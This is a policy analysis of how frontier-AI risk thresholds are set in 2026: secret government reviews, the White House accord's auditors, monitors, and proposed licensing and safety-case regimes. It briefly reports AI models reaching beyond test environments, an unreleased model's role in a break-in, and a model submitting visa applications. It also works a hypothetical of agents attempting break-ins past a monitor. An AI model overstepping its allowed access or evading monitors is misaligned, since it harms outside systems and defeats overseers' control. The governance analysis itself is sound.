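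On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. People briefed on the meetings described its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". It excludes open models, although officials told companies that they were considering extending it to them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

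During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. This provision goes further than most rules on AI releases because it covers a company's internal use of a model before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that earlier proposals overlooked such use, and that an unreleased model took part in OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face.

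Companies left the meeting without a copy of the document and were not allowed to photograph it. A month later they were working partly from memory and were unsure how to contact the government, who would review their models and which models counted. One source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the definition of which models counted amounted to officials telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies that had not been invited would have to decide whether to join the scheme without having seen it.

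At the Seoul summit, companies had promised to set thresholds with input from their home governments. In 2026 the US government set a threshold itself, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on the draft framework. The people exposed to the risk could not read the threshold or the framework.

| Decision | Who set the level | Evidence | Public criterion | How the company could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
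| Withholding Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Tests by Anthropic and outside groups | None | It was the company's own decision |
| Export controls, June | Commerce Secretary | Amazon's report and an unpublished government assessment | None | Negotiate, or sue while the order is in force |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | White House offices, with OpenAI's agreement | A preview of the model | None beyond "Mythos-like" | Refuse, and risk export controls |
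| Choosing covered models, from August | NSA director | Classified tests | Undefined terms, known from leaks | No known appeal; can decline to take part |

### Elected judgement or unchecked discretion

The case for a government role starts from a legitimacy that companies lack. An editorial in The Economist, republished by Mint, argues that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and then leave the testing of models to technical bodies. It calls the administration's efforts "a mess". By that standard the administration fell short, because it chose a level of risk without saying what it was and then stayed involved in testing.

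A columnist at Semafor defended the secrecy, arguing that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for its own attacks and defences, and that it would want to keep those abilities private anyway. Hiding the test questions also prevents developers from training their models to pass. But an agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills is not a disinterested judge of whether other people should have them.

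The government's speed also counts in its favour. It acted three days after Fable's release, whereas Congress had not passed any law on frontier models. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, a slower process might have come too late.

Critics consider the same freedom of action dangerous. In October the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the executive branch can pull a model from the market without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. A president could use that power against a company whose chatbot he considers "too woke". Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, had already indicated that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

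Because Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon, favouritism was an obvious suspicion in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* observed that it was unclear why the government had singled out the company's models, and public guidance on the threat and the remedy could have ended the speculation. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a grudge, since OpenAI was on better terms with the government and also faced a restriction. But the government treated OpenAI much more gently, making a request before its launch, whereas it had threatened Anthropic with prosecution after a launch. The difference may be explained by OpenAI having worked with officials on its release for some time, although Anthropic had done the same.

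Some smaller developers of open models told Nolan they worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Others in the industry expect companies outside the framework to benefit because they face fewer obstacles. Without the framework's text, neither group can tell which outcome to plan for. Customers are also exposed. Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on Fable lost access to it without warning on a Friday evening.

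The interventions also favoured Americans over foreigners. As written, the June letter would have cut off foreign users such as a Canadian hospital, while leaving all American users, including criminals, with full access. That makes sense if the aim was to keep the model from Chinese or Russian military intelligence, the concern reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). It makes little sense as a limit on the risk to the public, at home or abroad. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos were American, and in August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

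Some people who want more oversight than the United States had in early 2026 still oppose this kind. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan in 2025, argued after the Mythos announcement that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body. He also argued that industry and its opponents would both try to capture such a body (Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to handle oversight in public view.

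### Public thresholds, secret tests

The administration had a precedent for publishing more. For decades, American export controls have set public limits for sensitive technology, such as the length of an encryption key in bits or the performance of a computer, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified. The consultant De Mooy (2026) proposes the same division for AI in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The government would publish which capabilities lead to a review and the standard of evidence it applies, but keep its attack tests secret. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need a review.

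Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a way to do this under existing rules. Once officials know which technical features concern them, the Commerce Department could add those features to a holding category of its export-control list, so that every developer would know which features are controlled.

The precedent fits AI imperfectly. An engineer can count the bits in an encryption key and know for certain whether a product is over the limit, but a measurement of hacking ability depends on the test. Suppose the government announced that it would review any model able to take over a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts, but kept the test networks secret. A developer could build similar networks and test its model on them. If the model succeeded 5% of the time, the developer could plan on no review, and if it succeeded 80% of the time, the developer could expect one. At 45%, the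 developer would have to ask the government, because the government's networks might be a little easier than its own. The public threshold would therefore remove most of the doubt for models that score well above or below it.

The computing power used in training is a simpler public number, and a developer knows it in advance. De Mooy would use it only for a first screening. Better algorithms make a fixed figure obsolete, and later training can add dangerous abilities without much computing power.

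She also wants a time limit on each review, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Officials would have to give the company written reasons, with narrow redactions for secrets, and let it appeal to a different authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. None of this would reveal any test questions. These rules would have forced Lutnick to explain in June what was wrong with Fable and how to fix it.

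These are mostly rules about procedure. With De Mooy's published threshold, a company would know when to expect a review, and each decision to restrict a model would have to refer to a published standard. She doesn't say how much risk that standard should allow.

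## The White House accord and its external auditors, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). With it, the US government moved from restricting individual models to a general agreement on how companies should check their own models. The accord was voluntary and gave outside auditors a formal role.

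Company leaders had asked for more two weeks earlier. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development and for a law requiring transparency and outside audits at all American frontier companies, with evaluators working permanently inside them. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit such evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Three of the six companies had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases at Anthropic alone.

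### One page, four layers

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. All six companies had joined the Seoul commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed at Seoul.

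The text fills a single page, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
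2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal and external checkers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and listed companies have worked in much the same way for decades. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says this is because managers should not be the only people who judge whether their own controls work. The first layer also covers models before release, which the EU's rules may not do.

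The commitment is loosely worded. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, points out in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. This states a belief, so no company can break it. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The closing sentence is somewhat firmer, because the companies call themselves "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

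### No penalty, no method and no level of risk

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to The National Law Review, it lacks penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance, a certification process and technical standards for the auditors' tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it also has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. The AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted that the text neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor provides a way to measure them.

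The accord also sets no level of acceptable risk, either as a probability of disaster or as a capability at which a company must stop. It leaves in place the thresholds that the same companies promised at Seoul, but doesn't direct the new auditors to check them.

The clause on hacking comes closest to setting a limit. Companies are to ensure that their models do not hack in unintended ways, which is a red line if taken literally. But no monitoring system catches everything, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported incidents before they signed. The accord leaves each company to decide how much unintended hacking is tolerable. For biological and chemical threats, companies have only a duty to monitor.

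### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
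| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance with the accord |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. An auditor that starts on 31 December may also have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to audit against. It could spend that month helping the company write them, but it would then be checking its own work.

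The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, does not name anyone to write the standards. Its wording, "minimum internal standards for internal controls", suggests that each company will write its own. The companies have also promised to develop standards together, but that carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Nothing reported from the meeting assigns a government agency to write or approve the standards. The companies therefore remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler objected in October in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026).

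Neither the accord nor the reported parts of the December statement names any auditors. METR already reviews Anthropic's risk assessments and could become its auditor, but another company might prefer an accounting firm or a security consultancy.

### What the task force does

The officials at the December meeting came mainly from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

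The force coordinates federal policy on AI. It is also to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. The force could use the consultation to ask Americans how much risk they would accept, though nothing requires it to.

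The force also responds to incidents. Its first "action" followed a test in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

Its power over the auditors is unsettled. In an interview on 12 October, Kupor suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He mentioned product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as existing tools. These laws can punish a company after someone is harmed, but they do not set in advance how much risk it may take.

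### An audit that a dangerous rule would pass

In an invented example, a company's AI agents carry out 2 million tasks a day. In 1 of every 100,000 tasks, or 20 times a day, an agent tries to break into an outside system. The company requires its monitor to block at least 99% of these attempts.

An auditor stages 1,000 break-in attempts, and the monitor blocks 990. The auditor also confirms that staff investigated every alarm. It can truthfully report that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. The number of break-ins that get past the monitor is still considerable:

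*20 attempts a day × 365 days × 1% missed = 73 break-ins a year*

The auditor has no mandate to say that 73 break-ins a year are too many. A 99.9% rule would allow about 7 a year and a 90% rule would allow 730, and a company could pass its audit under any of these rules. The board committee might not act either, because its duty is to see that the company fixes the problems its checkers identify, and 73 break-ins a year are within the rule.

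The auditor might also doubt the company's figure of 1 task in 100,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the same monitor misses 730 break-ins a year. The accord covers whether the safeguards work as intended, but a monitor can work as intended even if the company misjudged the danger. Whether the auditor may dispute the company's risk estimate therefore depends on its contract.

An auditor could volunteer the opinion that the rule is too loose, and a well-respected auditor might be hard to ignore. But it would have no agreed standard to cite, and the company could reply that it had hired the auditor to test a monitor. That reply would be reasonable, because an auditor the company chose has no more authority than the company to decide what risks strangers must accept. The weakness is that nobody else in the four layers has that authority either. Two of the layers are the company's own systems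 and staff, the third is a contractor and the fourth is part of the board. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, summed up one of the accord's terms as "We agree not to give the public a voice."

### Five tests of independence

Even for checking compliance, an auditor is useful only if it can report findings the company dislikes. The accord requires an "independent" auditor but doesn't define the word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of vastly different rigour. Her firm sells such audits and would profit from strict entry requirements for auditors, but the gap she describes is clear in the accord's text.

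The company selects its own auditor, so it could choose a demanding one or look for a lenient one. It need not disclose whether the auditor previously helped design the controls. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and wants other professionals to review the quality of their work. California laws signed in the autumn partly meet these aims by creating a process for validating AI auditors.

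The accord does not specify who pays the auditor, but the company hires it and so presumably pays it too. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but that profession has developed rules on independence over decades. AI auditors have fewer such rules and, at least under the accord, very few customers, so a firm specialising in this work would lose a sixth of its market if it offended one signatory.

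The contract also determines how much access an auditor gets. An auditor needs logs, unreleased models and staff who will answer questions to find out what a monitor misses, and the accord guarantees none of these. A company could limit the audit to the controls it considers strongest. Desai points out that customers may then mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system.

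Access is of little use to auditors who lack the right skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Few firms are strong in both areas. The American accountants' institute has started to combine them in a joint service that pairs a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

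The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require them to be published. The public may therefore learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. Officials have other ways to find out. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the FTC planned to compel testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, which had examined several of the summer's incidents. Such testimony would help the government, but compelling it may make companies more reluctant to let auditors see everything.

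Finally, the auditor cannot stop a release. When it reports a problem, the committee must ensure that the company fixes it, but the accord does not require the company to do so before releasing the model. In the week of the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. OpenAI made that decision itself, and if it had chosen to release the model, an auditor under the accord could only have complained to the board.

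Auditors could have a limited veto without setting the acceptable level of risk. An auditor could block a release when the company breaks its own rule, for example if the monitor in the example above blocks only 95% of attempts. To block a model that complied with the rule, the auditor would need authority from somewhere else to judge how many break-ins are acceptable.

### A start, or a substitute for law

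Speed is the accord's clearest advantage. The companies signed about two weeks after Amodei's call for regulation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same elements, including independent outside evaluation, but nobody knows when or whether it will pass.

It also matters that six rivals accepted the same structure in the agreement, which Zuckerberg called "a significant positive step". A company is less likely to skimp on controls if it believes its competitors are paying for them too. But this depends on each company being able to see that the others comply, and confidential audit reports would not show that.

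The accord could also inform later legislation. According to its text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Legislators would learn from a year of audits what auditors can find out and which kinds of access they need. The National Law Review adds that companies know things about their models that regulators may not, and that a law prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though important questions remain open.

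Earlier voluntary commitments give some reason to doubt the accord. President Biden obtained more detailed safety commitments from similar companies in 2023, and three years later they had not led to a federal law. The former CFIUS official suggests judging the accord by the legal test for that committee's own agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The December dates help with verification, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or does not, but they don't help with enforcement.

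AI Central is more cynical. It argues that the companies gave up nothing, because every signatory already does everything in the four layers, and predicts that a similar law would burden smaller competitors, who would have to build all four from scratch. The warning about smaller competitors is fair, and Desai shares the concern about cost. But the claim that the companies gave up nothing goes too far, since outside testing was mostly optional in their own 2025 frameworks.

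The accord may also be less voluntary than it looks. Michael said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", and the June controls made that threat credible. The Cato Institute thinks people could read this as "jawboning", in which officials get companies to agree to something by hinting at penalties for refusal that no law prescribes. It adds that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and that there is no threshold for deciding when a company has failed.

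Some critics therefore call the accord toothless and others call it coercive, and both can be right. A company faces no stated penalty for hiring a weak auditor, but officials it displeases may still penalize it. At the December meeting, the companies agreed their dates with a group that included Ferguson, whose agency was investigating two of the companies. That pressure may well get the auditors hired on time. But officials have not stated how much risk they would tolerate either, so a company that wants to satisfy them has to guess.

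## Proposed institutions for dividing the decision

By late 2026, politicians, companies and researchers had proposed six main ways to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Most would give governments a larger role than they have now. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, concludes that such decisions must ultimately rest with a government that answers to Parliament. It lists ten gaps in British policy, starting with the lack of a definition of acceptable harm.

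A government that accepts this responsibility still has to connect its judgement to the people who test models and those who can stop them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. Outside evaluators, for example, can warn a company but cannot stop it.

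### Hazard levels and resident examiners

The United States already sorts nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy paper, proposes doing the same for AI models. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

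Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check safeguards while a model was still being developed. They would not oversee business decisions or content moderation. In its section on military AI, the paper also proposes penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks. It does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release.

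Several proposals would have the federal government set AI safety standards. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed binding federal standards for every developer's safety framework, with government examiners to enforce them. In September, ARI joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking Senate leaders to let the government, rather than companies, set mandatory standards. Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan would have NIST write standards for catastrophic risks and require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell is the top Democrat on the Senate committee responsible for AI and may chair it from January, since her party won the Senate in November.

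A hazard level is a capability threshold, so officials could write the scale without stating a probability of disaster, though the safeguards they require would imply one. Those requirements would at least apply to every company, and the public could read them.

Opponents expect such rules to be rigid. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* argues for NIST's usual approach of writing voluntary guidance with companies and revising it continually. Quick revision is an advantage in this field, but a company can ignore voluntary guidance when following it becomes expensive, which returns the decision to the company. ARI would instead keep the standards binding and revise them in cycles, drawing on industry practice, the government's own analysis and independent experts.

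### Permission for each release

Licensing is an older idea. According to CSET, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched how such a regime could be introduced in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval both to train a model and to release it. A dissatisfied regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model.

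The most concrete American version is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* sets out how it would work:

1. Before releasing a covered model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned uses.
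2. The NSA has 30 days, and can take another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
3. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.
4. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

This would make the voluntary review in the June executive order mandatory. It would also concentrate the work in one agency, the NSA, which would estimate the risk and in effect set the acceptable level by recommending more safeguards for one model and none for another.

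Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and license the companies themselves, on the model of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities. Her plan is an outline, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company".

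The June export controls showed that officials can withhold permission without stating a standard, and that a company that depends on their goodwill may not dare to object. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a separate bill that senators were negotiating in September would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. The senators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model, so that companies could challenge the decision. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", so judges might have ended up defining it.

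Deadlines protect companies from a slow agency, but if a missed deadline counts as permission, an agency with too few testers will let through the models it had no time to examine, which may well be the most complicated ones.

### Private verifiers under a public standard

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would set the outcome that companies must achieve and license private bodies to make sure the companies achieve it. Each company would have to hire one of these bodies, and the bodies would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the bodies and could withdraw their licences.

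The appeal is that elected officials make the value judgement while specialists, whom the government may struggle to recruit, do the technical work. California has started to set up the technical side. Senate Bill 813, signed in the autumn of 2026, creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and another new law sets up a state registry of AI auditors. According to Random Lengths News, Governor Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on both, and Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on his November recommendations.

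OpenAI's programme suggests how independent verifiers are when a company sets the terms. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. A law could make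 access a condition of doing business, so verifiers would not have to negotiate for it.

Gottheimer doubts that outside testers could replace government reviews, because the testers lack capacity and security clearances. ARI would start with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only once their market is robust enough to resist capture by the companies they check.

Rare disasters pose a harder problem, because the government cannot easily tell a good verifier from a lax one by its results. Suppose the limit is 0.01 percentage points of added risk a year, and a lax verifier approves a model that really adds 0.1 points, ten times too much. The chance that the model causes no disaster in ten years is still very high:

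*(1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 99%*

A lax verifier would almost certainly have no accidents on its record, and its lower fees might win it most of the market. A government could partly solve this by counting near misses, which are more common than accidents, or by giving verifiers a model with hidden flaws to see who finds them. Both methods require technically skilled officials, so a government that relied on private verifiers would still need to hire experts.

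### The federal bill

The main bill before the outgoing Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes the licensed verifiers but not the public standard. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as a narrower successor to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a draft they had released in June. De Mooy describes the draft's main tools as transparency, independent audits and security testing.

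According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the act would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Larger developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

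Companies would therefore go on setting their own thresholds in ordinary times, and the government would overrule them only in an emergency. When it could do so would depend largely on what counts as "imminent". A model about to escape from a laboratory would surely qualify, but one that adds a small chance of an epidemic every year for decades might never qualify, though it could cause more deaths on average.

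The bill's future is uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original draft would have overridden state rules for three years, and that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. By late November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

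Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump could veto a bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged the industry's "self-policing". Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Wiblin thinks that will be hard at today's level of concern, but that narrower measures such as incident reporting are more likely to pass.

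### Making the company prove its case

Under a safety-case system, the developer has to persuade the regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer submits its argument and evidence, outside assessors comment, and the regulator accepts or rejects the argument. Belfield would require a safety case even before training, citing those that operators submit for nuclear power plants. The Future of Life Institute also puts the burden of proof on the developer, and would let the government, or auditors it accredits, prohibit a release.

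Parts of the idea have support inside the industry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the outline for a law that Dario Amodei published on 30 November. Under the proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, and meet mandatory safety thresholds before going further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a more capable one.

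A safety-case system can resemble licensing, since both end with an official's decision. They differ most when the evidence is unclear. A licensing agency that runs its own tests and finds nothing alarming will probably approve the model. Under a safety-case system, the company has to persuade the regulator, who can refuse just because the company has not answered a serious doubt.

Some people think no company could meet such a burden. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that few people expect that anyone can truly certify a model as safe, because safety testing relies on knowledge from past mistakes. It adds that aviation took decades of new regulation and technical advances to become safe. If "safe" means free of risk, the point is correct and a regulator would have to refuse every frontier model. A safety case aims only to show that the risk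 is below some limit, but this works only if the regulator has stated the limit. Otherwise the company does not know what it has to show, which was much like Anthropic's position in June.

The company also chooses what to put in its case. A regulator may not know that the company ran a test and left it out, or that one of the company's scientists objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the company would record, before acting on each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. A supervisor with the power to stop the company would read the full record, including the objectors' names, while the public would get a summary without those names.

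They do not think companies should wait for that supervisor to exist. They examined fifty older safeguards from other fields, such as referees and stock exchange trading halts, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. A company could therefore start by publishing who can stop a release and whether anyone ever has. This would show outsiders where to direct their objections, though it would not lower the risk by itself.

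### Panels of citizens and interested groups

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 clearly preferred mixed panels, but these play only a small part in the proposals of 2026. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes panels of different interest groups and cooling-off periods to keep large companies from dominating a new AI supervisor. Jayapal would reserve seats on company boards for a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. These directors would influence their own company's decisions but would not set a limit for the industry.

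A citizens' panel is better suited to choosing a level of risk. Organisers would draw perhaps 100 people by lottery so that the panel roughly resembles the population. Members would hear from experts who disagree with one another, spend several days discussing trade-offs, and then recommend a limit. For instance, they might consider what yearly chance of an epidemic they would accept if AI brought new medicines five years sooner.

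An early experiment shows that ordinary people can take part in decisions about AI, though it did not concern how much risk to accept. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on one another's suggestions online. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants did not have the days of briefing and discussion that a citizens' panel would have, and Anthropic decided what to do with their answers.

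Whoever writes the briefing may steer a small panel. By chance alone, the share of a random group of 100 who favour a given limit can easily differ by 10 percentage points from the share in the whole population, so a vote of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence of what most people in the country want. Organisers could let opposing experts write the briefing together and convene several panels to see whether their conclusions match.

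A government could also ignore the advice, as companies can ignore the input they promised to seek at Seoul. A law could require ministers to respond publicly and explain any decision to set a looser limit than the panel recommended. The panel would still only advise, but ministers would have to defend their limit to people who had heard the arguments for a stricter one.

### Limits for risks that cross borders

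None of these national bodies answers to the people abroad whom a model could harm. The British MPs point out that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Alongside their report, they asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

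Belfield's more detailed plan for an International AI Agency takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model. The agency would monitor countries' safeguards and help them share in the benefits of AI. It would build on the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would start by testing models together. Governments would then agree on safeguards at the AI summits, and the agency would monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

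National regulators would still handle individual models. A separate agreement would allow only countries with a certified system of regulation to import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join. The countries that control the chip supply would have a lot of influence over the limits that others must accept. This might make the limits effective but would do little to make them legitimate.

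The plan also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous data centres that inspectors can find. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

Rivalry is the bigger obstacle. Amodei considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely, and governments have not produced the shared thresholds they started work on at Seoul. Rosenbacke and colleagues respond by citing 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. That precedent supports inspection between enemies, but a model's abilities are harder to measure than missiles are to count. Cantwell suggests a much smaller first step, a direct line to China for when a serious AI incident threatens either country. It might help contain an accident, but it would not set a limit on risk.

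### Asking Congress or a judge to say no

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to permanently ban "superintelligence", including systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Legislators would set this limit, but someone would still have to decide when a model had reached human performance, and a company would have a strong incentive to say that its own model had not.

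On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

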